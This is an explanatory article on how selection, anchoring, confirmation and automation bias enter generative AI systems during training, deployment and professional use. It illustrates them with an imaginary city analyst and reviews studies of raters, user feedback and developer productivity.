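# Cognitive biases in generative AI: selection, anchoring, confirmation and automation bias from training to professional use

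## The stages of a generative AI system and the meanings of "bias"

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, images, computer code or other material in answer to a request. Its most common form in professional work is the large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Lawyers, doctors, programmers and civil servants use LLMs to find information, write drafts and suggest decisions. Both these users and the people who build the models bring cognitive biases to their work. These biases are habits of judgment that psychologists have studied for decades.

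A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated standard of correct reasoning. The survey *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) noted that Wikipedia listed more than 190 of them, few of which apply directly to machine learning. Four are closely relevant to work with LLMs. Selection bias is error that arises when the cases someone has observed differ systematically from the cases they draw conclusions about. Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first figure or answer one has seen. Confirmation bias means seeking, interpreting or remembering evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. Automation bias means following an automated output instead of checking it, and so repeating its errors.

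An imaginary case helps distinguish these. An analyst in a city government must advise the council on whether to renew a job-training programme. The analyst uses an LLM to gather evidence on such programmes, draft a report with an estimate of how many more participants find work because of the training, and recommend renewal or closure. The council will probably read only the recommendation and the estimate.

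### Training, deployment and use

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists six steps in developing such systems, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. Three broader stages are enough to trace human error through a system: training, which makes the model; deployment, which builds it into a product or workflow; and use, in which someone works with its outputs.

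Developers and data workers first choose the training text. They collect it from across the internet, delete duplicates, filter out harmful material and adjust the mix of topics and sources. The next stage is pretraining. An LLM is a network of simple processing units, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. The training program presents a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next piece of text with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the real one slightly more probable. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model, called a base model, can continue almost any text, but pretraining does not reward it for answering questions helpfully.

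Developers therefore train the model further by giving it examples of good answers to imitate. They also ask people to rate or compare several of the model's answers, then adjust its weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. These ratings are called preference data, and they can carry the raters' errors of judgment into the model. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the rater with an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. No such check exists for whether a report is balanced or a recommendation is wise, so the training signal has to come from human opinion or from other models that imitate it.

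Deployment turns the model into something an office can use. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combined several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. People make choices about each of these parts. In the imaginary city, the technology department writes standing instructions that accompany each request, such as to write for councillors and keep to two pages. It chooses the defaults, for instance whether the LLM searches the web or only the city's archive. It also decides where the LLM comes in the workflow, and so whether the analyst writes down an estimate before or after seeing the model's. Many systems now work as agents, which plan, search and use other software over many steps with little supervision. With an agent, the analyst may see nothing until the system has read and discarded dozens of documents.

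A model that works well in one place can fail in another. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) gives the example of a healthcare algorithm moved unchanged from a research hospital to a rural clinic. If the algorithm assumes the hospital's level of resources, it will allocate care badly at the clinic.

During use, the analyst writes a prompt, the model produces an output, the analyst reviews it, and someone makes a decision. Errors can arise here even when the output is correct. Danks and London called one such error interpretation bias, a mismatch between the information an algorithm provides and the information its user needs. For example, the LLM might write that there is "strong evidence" for job training, and the analyst might take this to mean a large effect when the studies show with high confidence that the effect is small. The stages also form a loop,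 since developers use feedback from users to update their systems.

### Three meanings of "bias"

People who write about AI use the word "bias" for at least three different things, often without saying which. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, for example, narrowed its scope and set aside "bias", privacy and copyright, yet it discusses automation bias when it covers human autonomy. The bias it set aside is apparently the unfair treatment of groups, whereas automation bias is an error in users' thinking.

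Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, used a poker example to distinguish the meanings of "bias". Suppose a study finds that women on average play better than men, and reports a "gender bias in poker". This could mean that the study's estimate of how well men and women play is inaccurate, that the players depart from a theory of optimal play, or that players treat one another unfairly according to sex. Each meaning calls for different evidence and different remedies.

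In statistics, bias is error in one direction. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, give the usual definition, in which an estimator is any procedure for producing an estimate and its expected value is the average result over many samples:

bias = expected value of the estimator − true value

Errors that fall on both sides of the truth and cancel out do not count as bias in this sense. An estimator's average squared error equals its bias squared plus its variance, which measures how much its results scatter from sample to sample. A slightly biased estimator can therefore have a lower average squared error than an unbiased one if its results scatter less. Suppose that 30 percent of all participants find work, and the analyst has the records of only five. The proportion among the five is right on average, with an average squared error of 0.042. Adding one imaginary success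 and one imaginary failure before dividing gives an average estimate of about 36 percent, which is too high, but reduces the average squared error to about 0.025. Hahn and Harris use this estimator to show that a biased estimator, in the statistical sense, is not necessarily a bad one.

In everyday use, and most commonly in discussions of machine learning, "bias" means unfair treatment of groups, judged against a moral or legal ideal. Traag and Waltman define this kind of bias as a direct causal effect that people consider unjustified, and they stress that data alone cannot settle whether an effect is justified. They distinguish bias from disparity, a wider term that also covers indirect effects. In the American court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a company required a high-school diploma for work that did not need one, and race affected people's chances of having a diploma. On Traag and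 Waltman's definitions, the company had a diploma bias, which produced a racial disparity in hiring.

The third meaning, cognitive bias, concerns human thinking. *Don't "research fast and break things"* (2022), a guide to research ethics in computational social science, defines it as a systematic deviation from a norm of rationality. Traag and Waltman class selection bias as statistical, because it is a fault in a sample, but it becomes an error of judgment when someone relies on the sample without allowing for the fault.

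A system, meaning the model and the people who work with it, can have any one of these biases without the other two. Suppose the city also has the LLM read each applicant's file and forecast how many weeks they will need to find a job.

- **Statistical bias alone.** The forecasts are three weeks too long for everyone, because the available records come from a recession. Staff know this and subtract three weeks. The order of the applicants stays the same, so nobody gains or loses a place.
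- **Unfair treatment alone.** The forecasts are right on average for men and for women. Women wait longer because local employers turn them away more often. The city gives places to the applicants with the shortest forecasts, to improve its success rate, and women lose out. The staff have made no error of reasoning; they apply the rule exactly as the city wrote it.
- **Cognitive bias alone.** The forecasts are accurate and a fair lottery decides the places. A caseworker then estimates what each participant's coaching will cost, and the estimates drift towards whatever file number is on the screen. High numbers pull them up and low numbers pull them down. Over a year the errors cancel out and fall on all groups alike, but the caseworker is still anchoring.

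The three often occur together, and reducing one can increase another. Danks and London give the example of a law that forbids using a characteristic that helps predict an outcome. A developer must then depart from either the legal standard, by using the characteristic, or the statistical one, by leaving it out.

### Biased by what standard?

Danks and London take "bias" to mean deviation from a standard, and conclude that anyone who alleges a harmful bias has to name the standard. Their example is a self-driving car that is trained only on the streets of Pittsburgh but intended for use throughout the United States. The car may be unbiased by the standard of driving in Pittsburgh and still have a serious bias by the standard of driving across the country.

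Philosophers disagree about whether every systematic departure from a standard is a bias. Thomas Kelly, in *Bias: A Philosophical Study*, holds roughly that bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or a standard of correctness. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* offers the counterexample of a basketball referee who misunderstands one rule and makes the same wrong call against both teams equally often. The reviewer considers this referee incompetent but not biased. Kelly also allows a neutral sense of the word, as in "a biased coin", but Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing one. Psychologists who study judgment mostly use "bias" for any systematic departure from a standard, and would accept the referee's error as a bias. This broader usage suits the study of AI advice, where an error can do damage without favouring anyone.

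Researchers can assess human judgment by several standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, an article on how people with limited time and knowledge reason, describes two main types. An accuracy standard compares a judgment with the facts. A coherence standard requires a person's judgments to fit together under the rules of logic and probability, so a set of estimates can meet it and still be entirely wrong. An analyst who thinks a programme is more likely to have raised both employment and wages than to have raised employment breaks a rule of probability, whatever the programme did.

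Meeting one standard can get in the way of meeting the other. People may make the analyst's mistake because they average the two probabilities when they should multiply them. Hahn and Harris cite simulations in which averaging did about as well as the correct rule when the starting estimates were rough. What counts as a bias also depends on the theory used as the standard. Traag and Waltman point out that a preference for safer bets is a bias under one model of rational choice, but perhaps not under prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed as an alternative.

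Accuracy also needs careful definition. The Stanford article gives the example of credit-card fraud, which affects fewer than 3 percent of transactions. A program that calls every transaction legitimate is right more than 97 percent of the time but catches no fraud. Anyone judging such a program has to decide how much worse a missed fraud is than a false alarm, and anyone reviewing an LLM's work has to weigh missed errors against false alarms in the same way.

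Some questions in the analyst's report have correct answers, such as whether an evaluation found a rise in employment. Whether the city should renew the programme depends on how much the council values a job for one resident against other uses of the money, so no later event can show that the recommendation was accurate.

A third standard, what the person would conclude on reflection, is useful here. Before starting, the analyst would presumably agree that the order in which two studies appear on the screen should not affect the recommendation. A researcher can show the same studies to many analysts in different orders. If the recommendations differ on average between orders, the order has influenced them, whichever recommendation is right. Hahn and Harris describe social psychologists using this approach where the truth is hard to establish. In a 1967 experiment by Jones and Harris, participants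 read essays in favour of Fidel Castro and tended to believe that the writers supported him, even though the writers had supposedly had no choice of side.

The method works only if participants see the situation as the experimenter does. Hahn and Harris warn that experimenters cannot take this for granted, and the problem is especially serious with AI advice. Unlike a figure from a spinning wheel, a capable LLM's figure usually carries some information about job training, so an analyst who moves towards it may be reasoning well.

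Definitions of automation bias do not always distinguish justified trust from excessive trust. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, writes in *Generic risks and biases* that the bias occurs when people value conclusions from algorithms more highly than human analyses. Under this definition, an analyst is biased even if they prefer the LLM's figure because it has proved more accurate than the department's own. Bengio and colleagues define the bias as trusting AI outputs "without sufficient scrutiny", which is better but leaves open how much scrutiny is sufficient. That depends on how often the LLM is wrong about similar questions, how much a mistake would harm the city, and how long the analyst would need to check the original studies.

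## How the biases have been classified

Researchers have classified the biases of computer systems and their users in four main ways: by source, by kind of fault, by the stage of the system's life when the bias enters, and by the moment when it arises in a user's work with the system. Selection, anchoring, confirmation and automation bias do not fit neatly into any of these schemes.

### Origin, kind, stage and moment

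Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) classifies bias by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from society, its institutions or the designers' own attitudes. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology and from the choices designers make to work within them. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from those the designers had in mind. Friedman and Nissenbaum count a systematic error as bias only if it unfairly puts some people at a disadvantage. Their scheme therefore excludes the error of the caseworker whose cost estimates drift towards file numbers, because it harms no group.

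*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts AI biases into three kinds. Systemic biases arise from the rules and practices of institutions, which can favour some groups without anyone intending it. Statistical and computational biases arise from unrepresentative samples and from errors in processing data. Human biases are systematic errors of thought. The report classes selection and sampling problems as statistical biases, and anchoring, confirmation bias and "automation complacency" as human biases.

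The categories overlap, however. Schwartz and colleagues classify survivorship bias as statistical but define it as people's tendency to focus on whatever made it through a selection process. They define ranking bias, the pull of top-ranked search results, as a form of anchoring. They use "human reporting bias" to mean relying on automation instead of searching for information oneself, which is very close to automation bias. They took their definitions from papers in several fields, which probably explains the duplicates.

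Some classifications sort biases by the stage at which they arise. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, objected that people blame "biased data" for too many different problems. They divided the sources of harm into six categories, from data generation through the rest of the machine-learning process, to help developers find the right remedy for each. Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, identified 29 possible sources of bias across five steps, from data collection to deployment. Many can arise at several steps. For example, a team can leave out a group of patients when it collects images, prepares them or evaluates the model. Drukker and colleagues therefore mark the most likely step for each source, along with other possible ones.

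These schemes cover little of what a user does at each step of working with an LLM. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, asked 22 software developers how to avoid biased decisions, and grouped the answers by whether a developer would act before prompting, while prompting, while evaluating the response, or after applying it. The biases themselves can be grouped the same way. Before prompting, the analyst in the imaginary city may already have settled on renewing the job-training programme. The wording of the prompt can then carry that belief to the model, a route that *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts* (2025) explores for confirmation bias and for availability bias, the habit of judging by what comes most easily to mind. While reading the answer, the analyst may stay too close to the LLM's estimate, and after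 pasting the answer into the report, they may never go back to it.

*BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) instead sorts users' biases by the stage they affect: the presentation of information, its interpretation, the value given to it, recall or decision-making. It avoids sorting them by cause because psychologists have no widely accepted theory of what causes cognitive biases. Anchoring falls under presentation. The paper's list of 20 biases relevant to AI includes neither confirmation bias nor automation bias.

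Researchers have also begun to classify errors in the models' own answers. *CogBias* (2026) sorts them into 11 categories within four families. Three families follow human psychology. The fourth covers errors that come from how developers train LLMs and has no direct human counterpart.

### A taxonomy for developers who use LLMs

Zhou and colleagues also classified the biases and tested their classification by watching people work. They began with ten categories from *A Tale from the Trenches*, a 2020 study of programming without LLMs by Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues. According to Communications of the ACM, the researchers in that earlier study observed ten professional developers in their own work settings and interviewed 16. Two of those researchers, Souti Chattopadhyay and Rahul Pandita, also worked on Zhou's study.

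The ten categories gave a puzzling result. Developers' actions with an LLM were more often biased than their other actions, and the developers more often had to undo them. Yet biased actions as a whole were not significantly more likely to need undoing. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the old categories missed biases peculiar to work with LLMs, and made a new list in five steps:

1. They merged 37 biases from a review of software-engineering research with Wikipedia's list of cognitive biases, which gave 239. A check of 40 recent papers added none.
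2. One researcher removed eight duplicates and a bias with contradictory definitions, leaving 230.
3. That researcher and a cognitive psychologist excluded 77 as irrelevant, leaving 153. Some of the 77 concern only how people work with other people.
4. The psychologist and a second researcher set aside 63 as heuristics (mental shortcuts), logical fallacies or other effects, and kept 90 as biases.
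5. All three sorted the 90 separately, then negotiated until they agreed on 15 categories.

Each category groups biases that affect decisions in a similar way, whatever their cause. The fourth step is the most open to dispute, because another team might well have kept some of the 63 removed there. Gulati and colleagues, for example, use "heuristic" and "bias" interchangeably.

Zhou and colleagues then observed 14 developers, seven students and seven professionals, for an hour each over Zoom. The developers thought aloud as they worked on projects they chose or on open-source ones. The researchers divided the recordings into 2,013 actions, such as reading code, writing a prompt or adopting a suggestion. An action could fall into several categories, so the rows below overlap.

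| Category | What it covers | LLM-related actions | Later undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant gratification | Taking the quick solution despite later costs | 156 | 46 |
| Suggester preference | Preferring an automated or systematic source without evidence that it does better | 102 | 22 |
| Familiarity preference | Keeping to known tools and approaches | 89 | 25 |
| Memory bias | Relying on what is recent or easy to recall | 80 | 26 |
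| Belief confirmation | Choosing or interpreting according to prior beliefs | 77 | 26 |
| Fixation | Holding to a first assumption despite new information | 76 | 33 |
| Optimism or pessimism | Misjudging one's own abilities, the tool or the likely outcome | 41 | 15 |
| Self-preference | Overvaluing one's own work and judgment | 31 | 12 |
| Humanization | Treating the tool as if it were a person | 14 | 3 |
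| Risk avoidance | Preferring certainty to the best outcome | 12 | 2 |
| Narrative preference | Attending to one side of a matter only | Under 10 | Not reported |
| Generalization | Judging a group by one case, or a case by its group | Under 10 | Not reported |
| Comparison | Judging an option differently when it stands beside another | Under 10 | Not reported |
| Resort to default | Keeping the default without looking further | None | None |
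| Conspiracy | Seeing meaningful links where there are none | None | None |

Zhou and colleagues judged 983 of the 2,013 actions biased, or 48.8 percent. Of the 808 actions that involved an LLM, they judged 456 biased, or 56.4 percent. That leaves 527 biased actions among the 1,205 that did not involve an LLM, or 43.7 percent. In their abstract, they describe the 56.4 percent as the share of biased actions that involved an LLM, but by the counts in their results that share is 46.4 percent (456 of 983).

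### How much weight the counts can bear

Two of the researchers decided which actions were biased and resolved each disagreement through discussion. They do not report how often they agreed beforehand, so readers cannot tell whether another pair would have reached similar totals. They also expected LLMs to amplify bias and could see which actions involved an LLM.

The researchers assigned an action to a category if it fitted the category's definition. Several definitions refer to a better alternative, and the researchers had to judge whether one existed. One developer accepted ChatGPT's suggestion of Chart.js, a library for drawing charts, because he already had it in mind and thought it was popular. The researchers coded this as belief confirmation, but choosing a popular library that one already knows may be sensible. They also coded saying "thank you" to ChatGPT as humanization, although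 57 percent of the surveyed developers thought such behaviour had no effect on the work.

Developers undid 29.8 percent of the LLM-related actions coded as biased and, by subtraction, about 29 percent of the others. If the coding had picked out bad decisions, the gap should have been wider. Fixation was an exception, with 43 percent of actions undone. Undoing is an imperfect measure, since some bad decisions come to light long after a one-hour session, but it is the only outcome the researchers recorded. It gives little support to the idea that half of what these developers did was a mistake.

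The comparison with 2020 also calls for caution. Using the older ten categories, Zhou and colleagues found bias in 47.1 percent of actions, compared with 45.7 percent in the 2020 study, which did not involve LLMs. The gap would probably be wider if LLMs made developers much more biased, though the two groups did different work in different settings. Within the 2026 sessions, however, the same categories show bias in 53.7 percent of LLM-related actions and 42.7 percent of the others. Developers may turn to an LLM when they would have taken a shortcut anyway.

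Then there is the size of the sample. Zhou and colleagues tested the difference between LLM-related and other actions as if all 2,013 were independent, but they came from 14 people, and one mistake can produce a string of actions. A developer who pasted in styling code that broke his page then had to undo a whole series of steps. Statisticians allow for such clustering with a rough formula:

effective number of actions = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

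Here n is the total number of actions, m is the average per person (144), and r measures how alike one person's actions are, from 0 to 1. The study doesn't report r. If r were 0.05, the 2,013 actions would carry about as much information as 247 independent ones, and the margin of error around 48.8 percent would grow from 2 percentage points to 6. If r were 0.2, the effective number would be 68 and the margin 12 points. These margins also assume a random sample, but the students came from one university and the professionals were recruited through the researchers' contacts. Fourteen people are enough to show that these behaviours occur, but too few to establish how common they are among developers.

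### Why the usual four overlap

Selection, anchoring, confirmation and automation bias are different kinds of problem. Selection bias is a fault of sampling, and a set of documents can have it before anyone reads them. Anchoring and confirmation bias are faults of reasoning that occur with or without a computer. Automation bias is named after the source of the advice, and the name does not specify what went wrong in the user's thinking. The user may have been in a hurry, may trust machines in general, or may have stuck to the first answer that appeared.

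Researchers classify the four biases differently. Vakali and Tantalaki (2024), in *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases*, trace biases in AI systems to four human heuristics. They class automation bias as a form of anchoring, with the AI's decision as the anchor, and place confirmation bias partly under anchoring and partly under decisions guided by emotion. Schwartz and colleagues list "selective adherence", which means adopting an algorithm's advice when it matches what one already believes. This combines confirmation bias with reliance on a machine. Zhou and colleagues group automation bias with deference to authority and have no category for selection bias. They assigned more than one of their 15 categories to 40 percent of the biased actions.

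One bias can also produce another. Vakali and Tantalaki describe a fraud analyst who examines some groups more thoroughly than others. The extra checks uncover more fraud in those groups, which seems to confirm the analyst's suspicion. The analyst's confirmation bias thus introduces something close to selection bias into the records, which may later be used to train a model.

In the imaginary city, a single act can fall into all four categories. Suppose the analyst favours renewal and asks the LLM for evidence that job training works. The LLM finds three favourable evaluations, misses two unfavourable ones, and estimates that ten more participants in every hundred find work because of the training. The analyst copies the figure into the report. The evidence is a skewed sample (selection bias), the analyst asked for only one side (confirmation bias) and kept the first figure (anchoring bias),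 and nobody checked it (automation bias).

Overlap of this sort does not make the four names useless. Medicine is just as untidy: "pneumonia" describes the state of the lungs, "influenza" names an infection, and one patient can have both. Doctors manage because they can test for each separately, and researchers can do much the same with bias by changing one thing at a time:

- **Selection bias:** compare the studies the analyst saw with all the studies that exist.
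- **Anchoring:** show several analysts the same evidence with different opening figures, and see whether their estimates follow the figures.
- **Confirmation bias:** give the same answer to analysts who favour renewal and to analysts who oppose it, and compare what each group accepts.
- **Automation bias:** plant an error in the answer, tell half the analysts that a colleague wrote it, and count how many in each half check it.

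If the analysts in the last test check a colleague's work as rarely as they check the AI's, they are careless about advice in general, and a warning about AI would not address the problem.

In *Beyond Isolation*, von Felten (2025) argues that researchers should study human and AI biases together, because the two can strengthen or weaken each other. An analyst inclined towards renewal may do little harm with an LLM that presents contrary evidence unprompted, but a great deal with one that agrees. Testing only the analyst or only the LLM would not reveal this. Adding up separate rates for the four biases would not give a valid total either, because it would count the analyst's one copied figure up to four times.

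The table lists the four biases by stage (training, deployment and use) to show where each can enter. Its entries are invented examples set in the city's job-training programme.

| Bias | Training | Deployment | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Developers collect many published evaluations that found gains, and few of the unpublished ones that found none. | The technology department limits the LLM's search to the city's archive, which holds reports only on programmes that the city kept. | The analyst reads the five studies the LLM lists and draws conclusions about job training in general. |
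| Anchoring | A rater compares two answers, and marks down the second because its estimate is far from the first. | The department designs a screen that shows the LLM's estimate before the analyst enters one. | The analyst would have guessed four extra jobs per hundred participants, sees the LLM's ten, and settles on nine. |
| Confirmation | Raters who believe in job training prefer answers that praise it. | The department tests the system only on questions that it expects the LLM to answer well. | The analyst asks why the programme works, and skims the paragraph on its failures. |
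| Automation | A rater accepts the score that another model suggests without reading the answer. | The department sets the report template to insert the LLM's recommendation unless someone changes it. | The analyst copies the estimate without opening the evaluation it came from. |

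## Selection bias: what the data and the users leave out

Whether a sample suffers from selection bias depends on the conclusion someone draws from it. For example, a collection of English web pages may be a good basis for claims about English web pages but a poor one for claims about what people write worldwide.

Suppose the imaginary city opens its LLM to 10,000 jobseekers and tries longer answers for a month. Each user can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down once, and 5 percent do. The people who like long answers are mostly heavy users, who are more likely to click.

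| Users | Number | Share who click | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the longer answers | 2,000 | 15% | 300 thumbs-up |
| Dislike them | 8,000 | 2.5% | 200 thumbs-down |
| All | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |

The ratings are 60 percent positive, so the technology department keeps the longer answers, which four users in five dislike. The size of the error depends on how many people did not rate and how much they differ from those who did:

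error = share who did not rate × (average among raters − average among non-raters)

Of the 9,500 users who did not click, 1,700 (17.9 percent) like the longer answers. The error is 0.95 × (60 − 17.9), or 40 percentage points. More users would not reduce it, since with a million the city would collect 50,000 ratings and still get 60 percent.

The department also cannot detect the problem from the clicks, because it would have received the same 300 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down if 6,000 users had liked the longer answers and everyone had been equally likely to click. To tell these situations apart, it would have to survey a random sample of the users who didn't click.

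### Which texts enter pretraining

Most LLM developers draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of more than 300 billion web pages. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive omits pages that require a login, including much of social media.

Developers then select from the archive, and their selection favours English. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) estimated the mix of languages in the training text of several openly available models by having each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt. English made up 43 percent of a Common Crawl sample, but an estimated 92 percent of the training text for Llama 3.1, 75 percent for Gemma 3 and 73 percent for Qwen 3. Russian made up about 10 percent of the sample, but an estimated 0.4 to 1.3 percent of the training text for these models. The method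 ranked the languages in roughly the right order for Llama 2, whose developers had published the proportions, which supports the general picture more than the exact percentages.

The missing text affects what the models can do. A small Llama 3.1 model solved 79 percent of a set of school mathematics problems when they were written in English, 62 percent in Russian and 53 percent in Japanese. Models trained with more computation on Japanese text scored higher on questions about Japanese culture, which suggests that adding more English text would not make up for the missing Japanese text.

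Developers also use filters to discard text that looks poorly written or offensive, which means someone has to decide what good text looks like. Filters that learn from Wikipedia and similar sources tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran 16 filters on web texts in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans use, and on texts in mainstream white English. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the African American Language texts. However, a computer program had sorted the texts, and it made many mistakes. When native speakers checked a sample from a similar collection, they found features of African American Language in only 23 percent of the texts that the program had classified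 with the highest confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names, so some filters may have been removing junk.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined four filters. A filter based on a list of sexual words flagged 77 percent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they do not give the risk for an ordinary sentence. Two students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters flagged. But the researchers chose many of the 500 because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the filters' error rate on typical text could be quite different.

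### Who rates the answers

Developers also make a selection when they hire people to produce preference data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, reports that all the raters in a 2022 Anthropic project lived in the United States, 68 percent were white, about 80 percent were 45 or younger, and more than 70 percent had a degree. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic described the raters' tasks and the platforms that engage them only in general terms. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists who supplies preference data as an open question in the field. Similar information is missing for some benchmarks, the standard tests of models. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) found that 17 of 29 benchmark papers that involved human annotators gave no demographic information about them.

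A narrow pool of raters does not always distort the result. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) used 550 raters, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom because of availability, and found similar answers across the demographic groups it recorded. This is much weaker evidence about people in countries with few or no raters than about differences within the pool.

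Choosing which raters to keep can also bias the data. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*) removed the raters who answered most inconsistently, the majority verdict on whether material was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Removing raters at random would also overturn some close votes, so the inconsistent raters' views may not account for the whole figure. Still, a developer who drops these raters as a routine quality check also changes what the model learns to treat as harmful.

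### Whose feedback developers see

After release, developers can collect ratings from users, but few give any. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant that Google built for its own staff. Users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6 percent of turns and in 2 percent of conversations. The sample left out anyone with ten or fewer requests, roughly the less active half of users.

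Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, assume that dissatisfied users are more likely to rate answers. They took a public set of answers, counted 62 percent as satisfactory based on another model's scores, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one. Only 26 percent of the simulated ratings were positive. Weighting each topic correctly raised the estimate to at most 38 percent, because dissatisfied users were still over-represented within each topic. Their best method produced an estimate of 55 percent, plus or minus about 17 points. It required a prior assumption about how much more likely dissatisfied users are to leave a rating, centred on 2.5 times.

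A company can't work out this ratio from clicks alone, although Morandi and Viswanathan write that it can get the ratio from its own feedback. The balance of thumbs-up and thumbs-down also depends on how many users are unhappy, which is unknown. In the city, unhappy users clicked less than happy ones, so assuming a ratio of 2.5 would move the department's estimate from 60 percent to 79 percent, even further from the true 20 percent.

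Evidence from real products does not settle whether satisfied or dissatisfied users are more likely to rate an answer. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, 79.8 percent of 563,612 user ratings were positive. If dissatisfied users had been ten times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating, about 98 percent of all answers would have had to satisfy their users, which seems too high.

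Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, found signs that satisfied customers were more likely to give ratings. They had an LLM read 8,880 customer-service contacts, made by chat assistant or phone, and score each customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.62 for the 537 contacts that customers had rated and about 2.9 for the rest. The gap is less certain because they could check the LLM's scores only against customers who gave ratings. Most of those customers had used the chat, so differences between chat and phone may explain part of the gap.

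### Which sources a model finds

When a model searches the web, there is a further selection during use. The search tool ranks the pages it can reach and passes a few to the model, which may cite even fewer. Suppose 20 evaluations of job training exist, of which ten found gains and ten found none. Eight of those that found gains are free to read online, but only two of those that found none are. A tool that picks five of the free evaluations at random will return, on average, four that found gains.

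Every citation in the analyst's report may then be genuine and every summary accurate, so checking them one by one will not uncover the problem. The analyst would have to compare the citations with a fuller list, such as a register that records evaluations before anyone knows their results.

### Who drops out of studies of AI use

Selection can distort even a randomised experiment, as METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, described in its research on programmers. Its first experiment, in early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. A second experiment began in August 2025 and gathered data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI.

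Randomising makes the two sets of tasks comparable, but they include only tasks that developers listed. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Other people declined to take part for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20 percent. If the developer leaves two of those four out of the experiment, the measured saving will be 12.5 percent.

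In the second experiment, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18 percent for developers who had also taken part in the first, and by 4 percent for new recruits. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger. That assumes the developers correctly judged which tasks AI would speed up, and METR warns that their estimates of their own speed can be unreliable. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, used deliberately high values to explore how much selection might matter. It found a speedup of about 20 percent, compared with METR's overall estimate of about 6 percent, but its author does not offer the higher figure as a best guess.

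Surveys of AI users can be biased because they leave out people who tried AI and gave it up, or who never use it. Long questionnaires also lose casual users. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey about chat assistants, 81.4 percent of those who finished used AI daily, compared with 28.7 percent of those who stopped partway. The two groups' satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly (3.83 and 3.50), but only 20 of the people who stopped had rated it, too few to rule out a real difference.

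### Selective search and option position

An analyst who believes in job training and looks only for favourable studies will also end up with a skewed set. This is confirmation bias rather than selection bias, because the analyst's beliefs cause the skew. If an opponent of the programme used the same search tool and received the same five studies, the analyst's beliefs did not cause it.

Some researchers who test LLMs also use "selection bias" to mean a model's tendency to choose an answer because of its position in a list or its letter, which does not involve missing cases. A model that always picks A when it does not know the answer will get a quarter of such questions right if the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, and all of them if the correct answer is always A. Testers can detect this by shuffling the options. Morandi and Viswanathan also list position among the known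 biases of LLMs that judge other models' answers.

### Is selection bias a cognitive bias?

One objection is that selection bias is not a cognitive bias, because the error comes from the sample. A pocket calculator that averaged the city's 500 ratings would get the same misleading 60 percent. Traag and Waltman call selection bias a statistical bias, which is correct as a description of the sample.

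People choose most of the samples in this field, often for reasons unrelated to the question they later ask. Drukker and colleagues describe a data set that leaves out chest X-rays from portable machines. Patients who need a portable machine are likely to be sicker, so the data set loses many of the severe cases. Verhoeven, Bouisaghouane and Hulscher (2025), in *Explainable AI*, give a similar example from children's medicine, where records from specialist hospitals contain too many complex cases and too few routine ones. Although each record may be accurate, it is a cognitive error to overlook how the records were chosen.

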